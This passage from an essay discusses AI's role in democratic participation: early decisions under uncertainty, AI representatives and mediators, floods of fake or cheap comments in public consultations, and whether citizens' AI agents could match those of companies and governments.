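Deciding early also means deciding with little evidence. Dobbe and colleagues describe a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition system. The American Civil Liberties Union used it to compare members of Congress with a collection of arrest photographs, and the system wrongly matched some of them. People of colour made up 40% of those misidentified, which the organisation considered disproportionate. Amazon replied that the testers had set the confidence threshold too low for such a serious use. A town council would have to decide who was right, perhaps before any city had used the system for long.

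David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A society can easily control a technology when it is new, but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology has become hard to change. A trial with an end date is a partial solution. If a school allows AI in one subject for a year and has to vote again to continue, the families who want to keep it must win the second vote. During that year the school learns something about AI's effects, and its teachers probably won't forget how to work without it.

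Dobbe and colleagues want channels for dissent throughout a system's design, training and use. Such channels would help people who lose the first vote. For example, a family that had warned of a problem could later ask the school to check whether it had occurred.

### Letting an AI system speak for a person

Votes, petitions and consultations all take time, and an AI representative could save people some of it. In the earlier example of a town campaign, an evening's work cost a resident $20 but was worth only 20 cents to her. If an AI system could do the work and require only 10 cents' worth of her attention, she would take part.

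AI already seems to help people complain. Shin, Kim and Shin (2024), in *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, analysed more than a million complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. They estimate that writing a complaint with a language model made the financial firm more likely to offer some relief, such as a refund. The software they used to detect AI writing makes mistakes, but an experiment also supported the result. These were individual complaints, so a refund did not necessarily change any rule. If clear writing helps partly because other complaints are muddled, some of the benefit will disappear once everybody writes clearly.

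Representing someone in a discussion is more demanding. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator on 5,734 people in Britain. Small groups gave their opinions on a political question, and the system drafted a statement meant to express their common ground, then revised it after they criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The human mediators were not professionals, so this is a modest result. The participants also spoke for themselves, and the AI only looked for wording most of them could accept.

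Park and colleagues (2024) came closer to building AI representatives in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and used each interview to create an AI agent to answer questions as that person would. On a standard social survey, the agents reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own two weeks later. A council could use such agents to estimate what residents think about a new question. But people sometimes change their minds during a discussion, so an agent that predicts what someone thought before a meeting may be a poor guide to what she would think after it.

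It is unclear whether people want AI to help run public deliberation. In a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) found that people were less willing to take part in a deliberation if AI would help run it, and expected the discussion to be worse. They call this an "AI penalty". People who already liked AI were less put off, so a consultation that AI helps run might attract different citizens from an ordinary one.

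Other surveys suggest much more enthusiasm. In 2021, IE University in Spain asked people in 11 countries about replacing some members of parliament with an AI system, and 51% of the Europeans were in favour. Two-thirds of Spaniards supported the idea, while 69% of British respondents opposed it. These answers may reflect opinions of politicians more than opinions of AI, and respondents did not have to consider who would program the replacement. Someone who distrusts their member of parliament can also still prefer to discuss local bus routes with other people.

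### Cheap messages and stronger agents

If taking part becomes very easy, officials may pay less attention to each message. This problem predates chatbots. When the US Federal Communications Commission consulted the public in 2017 on repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had used software to submit 7.7 million of them under invented names.

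Language models make such comments harder to spot, because each can be worded differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early model to write 1,001 comments for a federal consultation on health insurance in Idaho, more than half of the total received. People he tested could not reliably distinguish them from comments by humans. He told the officials what he had done and withdrew the comments.

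In 2025, Southern California's air quality agency received more than 20,000 comments opposing proposed rules to phase out gas heaters, the Los Angeles Times reported in 2026. The comments came through a platform that advertised its use of AI. When the agency contacted a small number of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written the messages. The board rejected the rules seven to five. The comments may not have decided the vote, since business groups also opposed the rules, and some senders may have been sincere.

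Even if every message is genuine, officials learn less from the number of messages when sending one takes little effort. Imagine two towns that plan to cut a bus route. In the first, 100 people would spend an hour writing a letter to object, and another 900 would spend a minute. In the second, 1,000 people would spend a minute but no longer. If residents have to write their own letters, the first council gets 100 and the second gets none. If assistants can write the letters in a minute, both councils get 1,000 and can't tell that the cut would hurt far more people in the first town.

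But an hour's work is also an unfair test of how much people care. A retired man with a mild preference can write more easily than a mother with two jobs who needs the bus to get to both. AI assistance would let the council hear from her. To learn how much she needs the bus, the council could ask residents how often they travel, or phone a random sample. It could also verify that each sender exists and has approved the message, which would have stopped the student who used 7.7 million invented names.

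These checks matter because cheap participation can lead officials to give each message less weight, which removes the reason to take part. The town campaigner joined in when her cost fell to 10 cents because she still had one chance in a thousand of making the difference, which gave her an expected gain of 20 cents. If officials respond to the flood of messages by giving each one a tenth of its former weight, her expected gain falls to 2 cents, less than the 10 cents it costs her to join in.

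The other objection is that companies and governments would have better AI representatives than ordinary people. Kulveit and colleagues recommended AI delegates in *Gradual Disempowerment* as a way for people to keep up, but the forum post *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that they would help only a little. Companies and governments could spend far more on their own agents. Someone who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but they are human, and she may outwit them. Her chances would be worse if she had a cheap model and the company had the best one available. A company can also give all its agents the same goal and information, whereas thousands of citizens' agents would each work for someone who wants something slightly different.

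Some evidence supports the first part of this argument. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had AI agents negotiate as buyers and sellers, and found that the deals depended considerably on which model each side used. Some agents also overspent or accepted unreasonable offers. Those models are now old, and better ones may avoid such obvious mistakes, but the side with the stronger model may still have an advantage. The forum post's claim about coordination is less certain. One reply to it suggests that agents whose users share values could coordinate much better than human negotiators. For example, they might discover within minutes that 300 couriers had received the same unexplained pay cut.

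An agent also can't give its user leverage she doesn't have. If a platform can easily replace all 300 couriers, a well-argued joint letter won't change that. And many people would get their agent from a company they might want to complain about. For example, a ChatGPT user who wants OpenAI to restore an old model would have reason to use another company's system to write the request.

Another reply to the post proposes that the government give every citizen an equally powerful agent, which would argue for that citizen's values in a kind of giant parliament with fixed rules. This would prevent rich people from buying better representation there. However, citizens would depend on the government to run the agents that criticise it.
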